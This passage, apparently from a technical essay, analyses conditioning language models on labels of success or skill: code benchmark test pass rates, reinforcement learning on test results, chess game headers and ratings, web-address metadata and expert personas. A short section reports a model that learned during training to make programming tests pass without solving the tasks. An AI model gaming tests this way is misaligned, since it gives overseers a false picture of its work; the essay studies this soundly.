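| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% |
| CodeContests, before added tests | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% |

To get from 62% to 4%, they made new test inputs by altering existing ones, for example by changing a number slightly or swapping letters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct human-written programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped evaluation problems with very few tests or with only one expected output, which a program could pass by always printing "YES". In the final version, 46% of the passing programs were still either wrong or too slow for a real contest.

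With 50 programs per dataset, the percentages are rough. The 30% for HumanEval is 15 programs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 44%. The 4% is two programs, with an interval from about 1% to 13%. The drop from 62% to 4% is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between APPS and the first version of CodeContests could be.

These rates also depend on how hard the researchers searched. They don't imply that 30% of the programs a model gets past HumanEval's tests on its first attempt are wrong. Let $V$ be the chance that a single program is correct, and $w$ the chance that a wrong one passes. The share of passing programs that are wrong is

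$$\frac{(1 - V)\,w}{V + (1 - V)\,w}.$$

If half of a model's programs are correct and 1% of the wrong ones pass the tests, only about 1% of the passing programs are wrong. If one program in a thousand is correct and $w$ is still 1%, about 91% of the passing programs are wrong. With a million attempts, a model can pass the tests for a problem far beyond its ability, and a program found that way is very likely a fluke. Li, Choi and colleagues note that the smaller numbers of attempts for APPS and HumanEval should, if anything, have made those datasets look better.

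The same formula applies to the prompt "The code below passes all its tests". For an easy problem, nearly all programs that fit this description are correct, so the wording makes no practical difference. For a very hard problem, most of them may be incorrect programs that happen to pass. The label can be accurate in both cases. A prompt saying that the code is correct for every valid input would better describe the goal, but few programmers can truthfully write that, so the model has fewer reliable examples to learn from.

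### Training on test results

Running the tests helps much more than claiming that the program will pass them. The version of Codex that solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems in one attempt solved 77.5% when Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem and kept one that passed. They chose the programs using the benchmark's own tests, so some of those counted as successes will have been wrong. Reinforcement learning on test results builds this check into training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described one widely used method in its 2025 report on R1, a model trained partly on contest problems with test cases. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of attempts that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it.

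Repeated attempts deal with one kind of luck. An approach to a problem is not yet a program, and a model may carry out a poor approach without a slip or spoil a good one with a typing error. Suppose it tries two approaches equally often, and they pass as often as the steady strategy and the gamble succeeded in the earlier example, 60% and 20% of the time. Out of 16 attempts at the problem, about eight use each approach, and the group's average pass rate is 40%. Measured from that average, the total score for the better approach is

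$$8 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 1.6,$$

and the total for the worse one is −1.6. The worse approach passes once or twice in a typical group, but its failures count against it and outweigh those passes. A model that merely imitated the passing programs would still use the worse approach a quarter of the time after one round, as it did the gamble.

If the model imitated its passing programs again after each round, and the pass rates stayed the same, the share of the worse approach would fall to 10% after the second round and about 4% after the third. A success prompt gives only the first round of this effect, while training can continue for thousands of rounds.

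A model with this training has less to gain from a claim of success. Conditioning can multiply a program's probability by at most $1/V$, so if a model already passes 90% of the time, the claim can raise any program's probability by at most about 11%, even if the claim is true and the model uses it perfectly. StarCoder passed about a third of the time before the researchers added their comment, so a program's probability could as much as triple.

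Repeated attempts don't correct for flawed tests, just as more games of 2048 didn't help the return-conditioned agent. The luck in a set of tests is fixed when someone writes them, so a wrong program that passes them once will pass them every time. Correcting for that luck requires averaging over tests as well as attempts, for example by generating new inputs for each attempt.

Many rounds of training can make this fault worse than prompting would. If an approach that merely satisfies the tests passes more often than an honest attempt at the problem, each round of training favours it until it crowds out the honest approach. Researchers at OpenAI, led by Bowen Baker and Joost Huizinga, reported in 2025 that one of the company's models had learned during training on programming tasks to make tests pass without solving the tasks. This is consistent with the theorem on success conditioning, because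 the success rate by the recorded label went up, but the label no longer measured what the researchers wanted.

Correct answers can also come from faulty reasoning. Models now usually write out their reasoning before the final program or answer, and a reward that depends only on the result reinforces every step in a successful attempt, including the mistaken ones. Whether further training removes these mistakes depends on how often they lead to the right answer. If sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and a particular error 30% of the time, training will gradually favour sound reasoning. If the question has only two possible answers, an error may succeed half the time, so sound reasoning has a smaller advantage. Training on results alone does not select against an error that never affects the result.

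Xumeng Wen and colleagues made the optimistic version of this argument in 2025. They found that base models often reached correct answers to math problems through flawed reasoning, but argued that rewarding correct answers still encourages sound reasoning because sound reasoning succeeds more often. Their argument assumes that the reward correctly identifies the right answers. If the tests are weak, a shortcut that works on the tested inputs may succeed as often as sound reasoning, and the reward then doesn't encourage one over the other.

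## Chess prompts that state ratings and results

Unlike a program's test results, which depend only on the program and the tests, the result of a chess move also depends on the opponent. A player can make a bad move and still win because the opponent replies with a worse one. A chess engine, which plays far better than any human, can grade each move regardless of who won, so chess is well suited to separating skill from luck.

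### The header of a recorded game

Most recorded games use a text format called Portable Game Notation (PGN), which places a header above the list of moves. *Chess_db* (Angelopoulos and Wielemaker, 2026) includes an example from 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The header names the event and the players, gives the result as "1-0" (a win for White), and has fields for both players' ratings. A language model that continues such a file therefore has a trait label (the ratings) and an outcome label (the result) in its context before it predicts any move.

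Ratings usually follow the Elo system, in which a difference of $d$ points predicts an average score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is 200 points ahead should score about 76%. After each game, the player's rating changes by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score and $K$ is a constant, often 20. A lucky win over an equal opponent adds 10 points, and an unlucky loss takes them away again.

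A result also depends on the clock. In blitz chess, each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) reports that 24.5% of blitz games on the website Lichess end because a player runs out of time. The winner of such a game may have had the worse position.

### A trap that beats weak players

A bad move can be common among wins. In an invented position, White can play a sound move or set a trap. The sound move wins 80% of games against weak opponents and 50% against strong ones. The trap wins 60% against weak opponents, who often fall for it, and 10% against strong ones. There are no draws. Ordinary players choose each move half the time, and 90% of the recorded games are against weak opponents.

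The trap is worse than the sound move against every opponent, yet it appears in 43% of the games won against weak opponents (60 wins with the trap for every 80 with the sound move). Suppose strong players set the trap only 5% of the time. The table shows what a model would do if it reproduced the choices made in games that match each header, and how often it would then beat a strong opponent.

| What the header states | Trap chosen | Wins against a strong opponent |
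|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 30% |
| White won | 42% | 33% |
| White won, weak opponent | 43% | 33% |
| White won, strong opponent | 17% | 43% |
| White is a strong player | 5% | 48% |

Stating that White won helps in every case, but it helps much more when the header also lists a strong opponent, since few strong opponents fall into the trap. White's own rating helps most in this example, because it also reflects games in which the trap failed.

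Angelopoulos and Wielemaker note that players already use databases to see which moves have won most often in a position. These databases include losses, so a move doesn't score well just because it is popular. The trap can still score better than the sound move if players save it for weak opponents. If players set nine in ten traps against weak opponents and played nine in ten sound moves against strong ones, the trap would win 55% of its games and the sound move 53%.

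### Models that receive ratings

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million blitz games from Lichess, with both players' ratings placed before the moves. A separate symbol for every rating would have left few games for each, and the model would not have known that 1500 is close to 1505. They therefore learned one vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and represented every rating $k$ as a mixture:

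$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1 - \gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000 - k}{2500}.$$

Allie represents a rating of 2000 as a mix of 40% weak and 60% strong. It learns to predict the result of the game from each position rather than receiving the result as input.

To test whether the stated ratings controlled playing strength, Zhang and colleagues had several versions of Allie and an older system play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Most versions received their opponent's rating as their own, so a perfectly calibrated version would have scored 50% against every opponent. The table shows the level at which each version played.

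| Version of Allie | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Samples moves at the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Plays the most probable move at a stated 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Opponent's rating, with adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 |

The version that sampled moves was roughly an even match for players below 2100, but it scored 11.1% against players above 2400. Its average error across rating groups was 127 points, which adaptive search reduced to 49. The search looks several moves ahead, spends more effort on positions where a human would think longer, and favours moves that lead to a good predicted result. That prediction is an average over won and lost games, so search doesn't have the weakness of conditioning on a win.

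A stated rating of 2500 thus makes Allie more likely to play the kinds of moves that grandmasters play, but it doesn't add the calculation grandmasters use to choose them. Zhang and colleagues observed that the versions without search lost pieces in ways strong players do not. Like AlphaCode's correctness label, the rating can only bring out abilities the model already has.

Ratings in the prompt had almost no effect in an earlier experiment. In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) further trained a language model with about three billion parameters on chess games, books and forum posts, leaving the headers as ordinary text. They then prompted it with different ratings and scored its moves as White on a scale where random moves average about 50%. It scored 59.4% for ratings of 700 to 1000 and 59.8% for ratings of 2700 to 3000, each with a margin of 1.0. Feng and colleagues suggest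 that the model learned one average way of playing for all ratings.

The model may also have been unable to produce grandmaster moves, since at 59% it was not far above random play. Another possible reason is that the prompts included the moves played so far. If those moves contain amateur mistakes, they are evidence against a stated rating of 2900, much as three buggy programs outweighed an instruction to write correct code.

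The prompts also included a winning result. In both printed examples, the header says that the model's side won on time, against an opponent rated 1,000 points lower in one and 2,000 points lower in the other. A player rated 1,000 points above an opponent should score 99.7%, so by Bayes' rule, stating the win could raise the probability of any move by less than 1%. The experiment therefore mainly tested the effect of the ratings rather than the result.

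The scoring is also unclear. Feng and colleagues write in the main text that they based the scores on win rates in the raw data, but in the appendix that they ranked the legal moves with Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The printed example for Black appears to rank the moves backwards, because the best score goes to a knight move that leaves Black's queen to be captured by a white pawn. If the whole test for Black used this order, a higher score meant worse play. However, the scores for Black varied as little with the stated rating as those for White, so the model's weak response doesn't depend on the direction of the scale.

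In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) got a clearer response from ratings written in ordinary sentences. They kept a network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong open engine, unchanged and trained an added component to adjust its moves according to a text prompt. The training data were human games with descriptions that could include the players' ratings, the opening and the time limits. As the stated rating rose, the probabilities of the main moves changed smoothly in the positions they examined. The training data contained no ratings under 600, and when the stated rating was far below that, the model partly went back to the engine's stronger play. Return conditioning has the same problem with targets outside its training data.

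Siu and Istead measured how often the model's top move matched the human's but didn't have the model play games, so they don't report its playing strength. On the blitz games that Zhang and colleagues used, Allie matched the human move 56.4% of the time, UniMaia 55.5% and the base version of ChessGPT 43.4%. Allie and UniMaia were both trained on samples balanced across player levels, which may have made the ratings easier for them to learn than for ChessGPT.

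### A header with two world champions

Some language models can play chess without special training if the prompt looks like a recorded game. In a 2023 blog post, the researcher Nicholas Carlini used this approach with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that completes text instead of chatting. The game header in his prompt named Magnus Carlsen and Garry Kasparov as the players, and the version in his released code gave them ratings of 2900 and 2800. The idea is that a game between two world champions will most likely continue with an excellent move.

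Siu and Istead compared this grandmaster header with one that gave the real players' ratings and the time limits. On the blitz games, the model matched the human move 55.0% of the time with the real ratings and 54.1% of the time with the grandmaster header. Two other sets of games showed a similar drop of about one percentage point.

The drop is in the expected direction, because a header that produced grandmaster play should make a model agree less often with ordinary players, but it is small. The unmodified Leela network, which is designed to choose the strongest move, matched the human only 41.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 still chose moves much like those of ordinary players, whatever effect the header had on its strength. The comparison also changed the players' names and added the time limits, so the ratings may not account for the whole drop.

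The header in Carlini's blog post also states a fixed result and gives Kasparov the white pieces. Siu and Istead used the version from his code, which omits the result. Zhang and colleagues had earlier reported a match rate of 53.7% for GPT-3.5, and their appendix prints the header from the blog. According to Siu and Istead, however, the code released with Allie also used the version without a result. If so, the gap between 53.7% and 54.1% does not show the effect of stating a result.

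### What is known about the result tag

In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on more than two million chess games. Each game was a single line of text that began with the result, sometimes followed by both players' ratings. A user could therefore prompt the model with a win for one side, much as one might prompt a return-conditioned agent with a high return. They also trained on separate sets of White wins, Black wins and draws.

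Noever and colleagues don't report whether the moves improved when the line began with a win. To check the model's consistency, they measured how often the higher-rated player won in the games it generated, which was 70.9%. But the result and the ratings both come before the moves, so a model could learn that high ratings go with wins and still produce moves unrelated to either. The average rating in the generated headers, about 2,637, doesn't measure the quality of the moves either, and about 10% of the moves were illegal.

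ChessGPT provides better evidence that a statement about an outcome can change a model's moves. For positions in which one move gives checkmate, Feng and colleagues added a comment such as "Now white can checkmate in one". The base model's share of correct answers rose from 26.5% to 71.4%, while that of the version trained further on conversations fell slightly, from 59.4% to 56.8%. Checkmate ends the game, so luck plays no part, and only a mating move fits the comment. But the comment also works as a hint because it reveals that a mate is available, whereas "White won this game" does not point to any particular move.

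None of these experiments changes the stated result while holding the ratings fixed. To do that, a researcher could take positions from games between players rated 2000, give each one three headers that differ only in the result, and have an engine grade the model's next move. If a stated win produced no better moves than a stated loss, the stated result would not be serving as evidence of good play. A large effect would be surprising, because White won 49.1% of the games in Badanin's training data, and for players like those, stating that White won can at most about double the probability of a move.

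A further test could look for the effect of luck by varying the opponent's strength. In the invented position, a model that treats the result as evidence should set the trap 43% of the time after "White won" against a weak opponent, and 17% of the time against a strong one. After "White lost", it should set the trap about two thirds of the time against either. The researcher would have to either grade only White's moves or supply a separate opponent, because a model that writes both sides can produce the stated win by having Black blunder.

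### Playing better than the training games

A model can also outplay its training data without any label. *Transcendence* (2024) reports chess models that beat the level of the players they learned from when sampled at a low temperature. If the model gives move $a$ the probability $p(a)$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$p_T(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the most probable move, and near zero the model plays it every time.

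Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the rest divide evenly among six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At 0.5 it plays that move 73% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. The effect resembles a vote in which the mistakes are split among many moves, so the best move gets the most support. *Transcendence* describes this as removing errors and doesn't claim that low temperatures produce new kinds of abstract reasoning.

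Voting fails when many players make the same mistake. If 60% of them make a tempting capture that loses and 40% find the right move, a model at a temperature near zero always makes the capture and does worse than the average player. The majority also outvotes a few experts who see further. A rating label can help because it gives more weight to the votes of strong players.

Low temperature also magnifies the effect of a success label, which can help or hurt. In the invented position, the sound move has 57% of the probability after the label "White won" against a weak opponent, so a model that always plays the most probable move would never set the trap. But if ordinary players had set the trap 60% of the time instead of 50%, the trap would still have 53% of the probability after the same label, and the model would set it every time.

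Allie's games suggest how much voting can improve play. Against 2500-rated players, the version that always played the most probable move performed about 120 points better than the version that sampled its moves, at nearly the same stated rating. It still performed 240 points below its opponents, and search closed that gap. Even where voting can remove mistakes that differ from player to player, the mistakes that come from the model's own inability to calculate remain.

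CHSM8, a chess model that Badanin released in October 2026, also learns from human games and plays its most probable move. After training on games by players rated at least 1800, it performed at 1837. Further training on games between players rated at least 2200 produced a version that performed at 1890. One would expect better examples to produce such a gain, although Badanin puts the uncertainty of a rating based on 1,000 games at about 30 points either way. These ratings come from matches against a weakened Stockfish, whose rating scale differs from that of Lichess, so they don't show whether CHSM8 outplays the people it learned from.

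### Asking for a style

CHSM8 is mainly meant to follow descriptions of a playing style, such as "solid, safe, risk-free chess". Badanin had language models write 30 million descriptions of how one side played, based on features measured on the board, and trained CHSM8 to predict the moves from the descriptions. A second stage of training taught it to prefer moves paired with the right description over the same moves paired with a wrong one. When the prompt said to trade queens as early as possible, the queens were off the board within 20 moves by each side in 53% of games before this stage and 67% after it.

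Training the model to follow styles made it somewhat weaker even when the prompt was empty. Its rating fell from 1837 to 1792 after the first stage of style training and was 1797 after the second. The 5-point difference between the two stages is well within the noise. Badanin expected a small loss because the training rewards matching a description instead of finding the best move, and the games were chosen for their descriptions.

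Badanin uses an "attack gap" to measure how a style prompt affects playing strength. The gap is the model's rating when told to "attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material for the initiative", minus its rating with no prompt. A model that follows the instruction literally gives up pieces without a plan and loses to an accurate engine, so a large negative gap can be a sign that the model is following the prompt, provided its strength without a prompt hasn't changed. Badanin warns that the measure can't separate faithful attacking from playing badly, and treats it only as a qualitative signal. The gap is also about 1.4 times as noisy as a single rating, because it is the difference between two estimates.

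## Source labels and expert personas

Nearly every web page has an address, which works as a trait label even though web pages have no scores comparable to chess ratings. A page from en.wikipedia.org is likely to be sober in tone and mostly accurate, whoever wrote it. Developers normally discard the addresses before training, so a language model has to infer the source from the text alone.

### Web addresses in front of documents

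Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put web addresses back into the training text. Their method, MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"), adds a line with the website's name, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", before each document for the first 90% of training. The model receives this line as input but isn't trained to predict it. For the last 10%, the documents have no addresses, so the model also learns to work without them.

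After 160 billion tokens of this training, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model with ordinary training. The ordinary method needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. The test prompts contained no addresses, so the gain came from better learning, not a better prompt.

The researchers then tried adding the addresses of two real websites to the prompt. Factmonster.com offers trivia, and boards.4chan.org is an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The table shows the MeCo model's accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with no worked examples in the prompt.

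| Address in the prompt | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 48.4% | 69.6% | 43.2% |
| boards.4chan.org | 53.6% | 47.8% | 66.7% | 41.1% |
| www.factmonster.com | 60.9% | 52.4% | 70.7% | 45.7% |

Gao and colleagues credit a six-point gain on commonsense questions to an invented web address, factquizmaster.com, in their introduction, but in their detailed results they report a gain of that size only for a real one, factmonster.com. They used factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, where the score with five worked examples rose from 51.2% to 51.6%. Across all ten tests, addresses chosen to suit each test raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and the ordinary model's from 55.7% to 55.8%. Invented addresses may therefore help a little, but the large gain probably came from a real one.

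It is also unclear whether the trivia site's address worked as evidence of accuracy. Trivia sites are full of short questions with short answers, so the address could have worked by indicating what kind of text to expect. Worked examples provide the same information, and five of them raised the model's score on CommonsenseQA from 54.7% to 63.8% without an address. The forum's address lowered that score by only about one point, although few people would look for facts there.

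The effect on toxicity was clearer. Gao and colleagues had the models write 4,096 passages from scratch and scored them with Detoxify, which estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. Starting the prompt with en.wikipedia.org made both models' output less toxic, and the reduction was larger for the MeCo model. The ordinary model without the address scored several times higher on toxicity than the MeCo model with it.

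As with claims of success, a label can have a larger effect when it is rare. Wikipedia supplied 0.256% of the documents in the training data, so its address can make a typical Wikipedia passage up to about 390 times as likely.

The addresses don't need to mean anything to speed up training. When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, the average score without labels was still 56.7%. Keeping only the ending, such as "org", lowered it to 56.2%, while short topic descriptions written by another model gave 56.6%. They conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping related documents together. The clusters in Paster and colleagues' ESPER don't need meaningful names either.

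This result does not extend to prompting with invented addresses. A random string can steer a model only if it appeared in training and the user knows which website it stands for. An address that never appeared in training can influence the output only through its words or its resemblance to addresses in the training data.

### Markers for preferred text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled training text directly by quality, which a web address doesn't show. They used a program to score every sentence or line, then put a "good" marker before those above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. To generate text, they started with the "good" marker. They compare this method to Decision Transformer. The two markers also play much the same role as AlphaCode's lines for correct and incorrect solutions.

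The experiments used small models, with 124 million parameters, trained separately to avoid toxic language, avoid personal information and follow the standard style guide for Python code. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with the markers. Using the markers from the start of training worked much better than introducing them during later fine-tuning. Deleting the worst documents also reduced unwanted text, but the markers gave the best overall balance between cleaner output and general ability. A model trained with markers can still learn from the bad text without imitating it.

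Chance plays almost no part in these labels, since the same sentence always gets the same score. But the scoring program can make mistakes, and Korbak and colleagues used it both to label the training text and to grade the output. If it regularly missed a certain kind of insult, the model could learn that such insults are good, and the grades wouldn't show it. Faulty code that passes weak tests goes unnoticed in the same way.

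The markers were also used for an easier task than getting a brilliant plan from a model. A label for a common success can remove rare faults, but it does little to make rare insights more likely. If 99 sentences in 100 are acceptable, the "good" marker can raise the probability of an acceptable sentence only from 99% to 100%, but that is enough to eliminate the unacceptable ones.

### When labels fail to help

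Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label on one model with 1.5 billion parameters. They labeled 90% of the training documents and mixed in the unlabeled 10% throughout training. The labels were full web addresses, descriptions of topic and format, or scores from 0 to 5 for educational quality. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests.

| Label used in training | No examples, no label in prompt | Five examples, no label in prompt | Five examples and a label in the prompt |
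|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% | – |
| Web address | 46.9% | 47.8% | 48.3% |
| Topic and format | 46.3% | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| Quality score | 45.8% | 46.6% | 47.0% |

Only web addresses sped up training, and they improved the test results noticeably only when the prompt contained worked examples. Of these labels, the quality score is the closest to words such as "excellent" in a prompt. Writing "Quality Score: 5" raised the average by 0.4 points, which left the model only 0.3 points ahead of one trained without labels. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's two-stage schedule but could not reproduce its benefit. They suggest that differences in the data, the model or the testing software may explain this.

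Korbak and colleagues' markers probably worked better because they measured exactly what the researchers wanted to change. A score for educational quality is only loosely related to whether the next answer on a test is right, so in Russo's terms it may be a proxy with low alignment. The training documents also came from a high-quality collection, so their scores may have varied too little to be informative.

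A model trained with labels can perform worse when the prompt doesn't include one. Gao and colleagues trained one model with an address on every document, leaving out the final stage of training on documents without addresses. When prompted without an address, it averaged 50.3%, more than five points below a model trained the ordinary way.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied the cause with artificial languages. They built 32 grammars by choosing between two sets of rules at each of five levels, then generated strings of symbols from each grammar. Some models saw labels for the chosen rules in half of their training examples, while others never saw labels. Each model then had to complete a string without labels, and a program checked whether the result was grammatical.

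Given the first five symbols, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, the model trained with labels for three of the five levels succeeded 7% of the time, and the model trained with labels for all five never succeeded. With 25 symbols, their success rates were 82%, 88% and 83%, respectively. Higuchi and colleagues found that the models trained with labels had not learned to infer the grammar from a short passage, presumably because the labels so often made this unnecessary. A model with ordinary training gets no such labels, so it has to become good at inferring the source from small clues in a prompt.

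Fan and colleagues also describe a way to strengthen a label's effect. For each possible next token $x$, they compare its probability with and without the label, then raise that ratio to a power $\gamma$:

$$p_\gamma(x) \propto p(x)\left(\frac{p(x \mid \text{label})}{p(x)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Ordinary conditioning corresponds to $\gamma = 1$, and they mostly used 1.5. If the label is a true report of success, the ratio is proportional to the action's chance of success. For a single decision, a power of 2 then has the same effect as a second round of imitating successes. But the method also strengthens the effect of misleading labels. In the invented example where writers cover the gamble's wins more often than the steady strategy's, a power of 2 would raise the gamble's share from 77% to 92%.

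### Expert personas on questions with right answers

People who use chat models are more likely to prompt them with "You are an expert in biology" than with a web address. Such a prompt looks like a trait label but is addressed to the model. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested prompts of this kind on nine chat models with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on factual knowledge, logic and mathematics, all with checkable answers.

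Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B benefited most, doing significantly better on 37% of the tasks and significantly worse on none when the persona was an expert in the question's area, such as ancient history. Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11% when the persona had a very narrow specialty.

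A simple persona such as "an expert in math" had no significant effect on average. The significant gains came from personas that another language model wrote after reading each question. These sometimes name the idea that the question tests, as in "an expert in properties of the ceiling function". Such a persona gives a hint about the question as well as describing an expert, much as "White can checkmate in one" reveals that a mate exists. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the claimed expertise.

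Luz de Araujo and colleagues also added details that should not matter, either one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. In the worst case, accuracy dropped by almost 30 percentage points. For each task, they report only the most harmful name or colour. Even if names had only random effects, the worst of twelve would fall about 1.6 standard deviations below their average. A drop of almost 30 points is too large to explain this way, and a separate analysis showed that irrelevant details also lowered accuracy on average.

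Because of this sensitivity, adding any sentence to a prompt can change the score. A fair comparison of prompts with and without an expert therefore also needs prompts with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports more harm from expert personas in tests of six models, most with seven or eight billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona makes the model prioritize following instructions over recalling facts.

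A simpler explanation for some of the lost accuracy is that the persona may have led the model to answer in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.4% to 46.3% with expert personas, and its score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Random guessing among MMLU's four options would score 25%, and a model that had only become worse at recalling facts should not do worse than that.

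One of their printed examples does contain a real mistake. They asked Mistral 7B for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, the model correctly identified a double one as the only losing roll and answered 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine losing rolls.

### Expert personas on open questions

The same personas improved some answers that had no single correct form. Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, and had another language model score each answer from 1 to 10. Personas that matched the task raised the score by 0.65 points for extracting information, 0.60 for science questions and 0.40 for reasoning. They lowered it by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics.

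These averages are rough because the margins of error in the detailed results are often around half a point. The effect also varied between models. The average over all eight categories barely changed for Qwen2.5 7B, rose from 7.23 to 7.46 for Llama 3.1 8B, and fell from 8.74 to 7.16 for Mistral 7B.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* They asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, matched to 38 expert roles. They asked each question with no role, with a general expert role, and with a detailed role prompt selected by either of two automatic methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored separate qualities of each answer from 1 to 5, without being told which prompt had produced it.

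| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role, found by text similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Detailed role, chosen by a model from a shortlist | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The overall averages were nearly equal, but roles made the answers deeper and less clear. Detailed roles had the larger effects, partly because Xiao and colleagues had written them to encourage professional terms and a specialist's way of framing a problem. The general role, such as "You are an expert economist", better isolates the effect of claiming expertise, and it changed the accuracy score by only 0.002 points.

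Roles helped most with requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain. The best method of choosing a role averaged 4.40 on these questions, compared with 4.38 for no role. For explanations, such as how interest rates affect inflation, using no role scored higher, at 4.44 compared with 4.32. Answers with detailed roles were also much longer and often included extra warnings, which a grader may mistake for depth. The accuracy scores come from one model grading another's answers, so they are weaker evidence than scores on an exam with a fixed key.

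### How chat training changes the prompt

For a base model, "a leading cardiologist wrote the following" is evidence about the text that comes next. For a chat model, "You are a leading cardiologist" is also an instruction, and training has rewarded the model for following instructions. The model can follow this one well by answering carefully in medical language, even if the facts are the same as they would be without the persona.

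A standard result about reward training makes the difference clearer. Such training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence. If training reached its exact optimum, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ would be

$$\pi_{\text{chat}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,\, y)/\beta}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The persona is part of $x$, so it can affect both factors. It is evidence about who is writing in the first factor, and it changes which answers earn a high reward in the second.

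Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and 80% of the time when the prompt says the author is an expert. The odds of a correct answer are 1.5 to 1 without the persona and 4 to 1 with it. If reward training multiplies both odds by 50, they become 75 to 1 and 200 to 1, so the chat model is right 98.7% of the time without the persona and 99.5% with it. The persona is equally strong evidence in both models, multiplying the odds by about 2.7, but it raises accuracy by less than one percentage point in the chat model, compared with 20 in the base model.

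The reward can also favour a professional tone when the prompt names a profession. If it favours that tone equally in right and wrong answers, the style changes but the accuracy doesn't. Xiao and colleagues found roughly this with the general expert role. An imperfectly trained model could lose accuracy by adopting the tone, for example by writing a long explanation where a test expects a single letter.

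The example assumes that the model learned in training which answer is correct for questions of this kind. If it did not, the second factor would be about the same for right and wrong answers, and a persona could still help as evidence. But in *Principled Personas*, a simple claim of expertise had little effect on average, even though some questions were difficult and the smaller models got many wrong.

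Other evidence fits the view that chat models treat a persona partly as an instruction. Hu and colleagues found that for models with more training on system prompts, such as Llama, personas helped more and did less damage in the system prompt, where the developer sets general rules, than in the user's message. Position should matter less if a persona were only evidence about the author. They also found that a "safety monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. The persona gave the model no new knowledge, but it made clear what behaviour the user wanted.

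By contrast, models trained on another model's written reasoning scored higher on reasoning, coding and science with every persona, whether or not its expertise matched the question. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the extra text in the prompt, which seems to trigger the kind of reasoning these models were trained on. If so, the gain is not evidence that the claim of expertise itself had an effect.

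In one reported comparison, models with more training to follow instructions lost more accuracy on MMLU and gained more on safety when given a persona. But the models came from different families, which also differ in their data and size. A cleaner experiment would give the same persona to a base model and to the chat model made from it. If chat training weakens the persona's value as evidence, the persona should improve the base model's accuracy more than the chat model's.

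### Signs that models still infer competence

Chat training doesn't remove the first factor in the formula, and some results suggest that this factor still matters. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models personas with education levels from "uneducated" to graduate. Each level raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, although the graduate persona broke the pattern. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order on 51% to 88% of tasks. For the smaller models and all the Qwen models, the persona's education mostly had no significant effect.

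If the models always gave their best answer and used the persona only to set the tone, an uneducated persona should have been just as accurate as an educated one. The drop in accuracy may mean that the models inferred what a person with that education would know. But accuracy would also drop if a chat model followed an instruction to play someone uneducated and gave worse answers on purpose.

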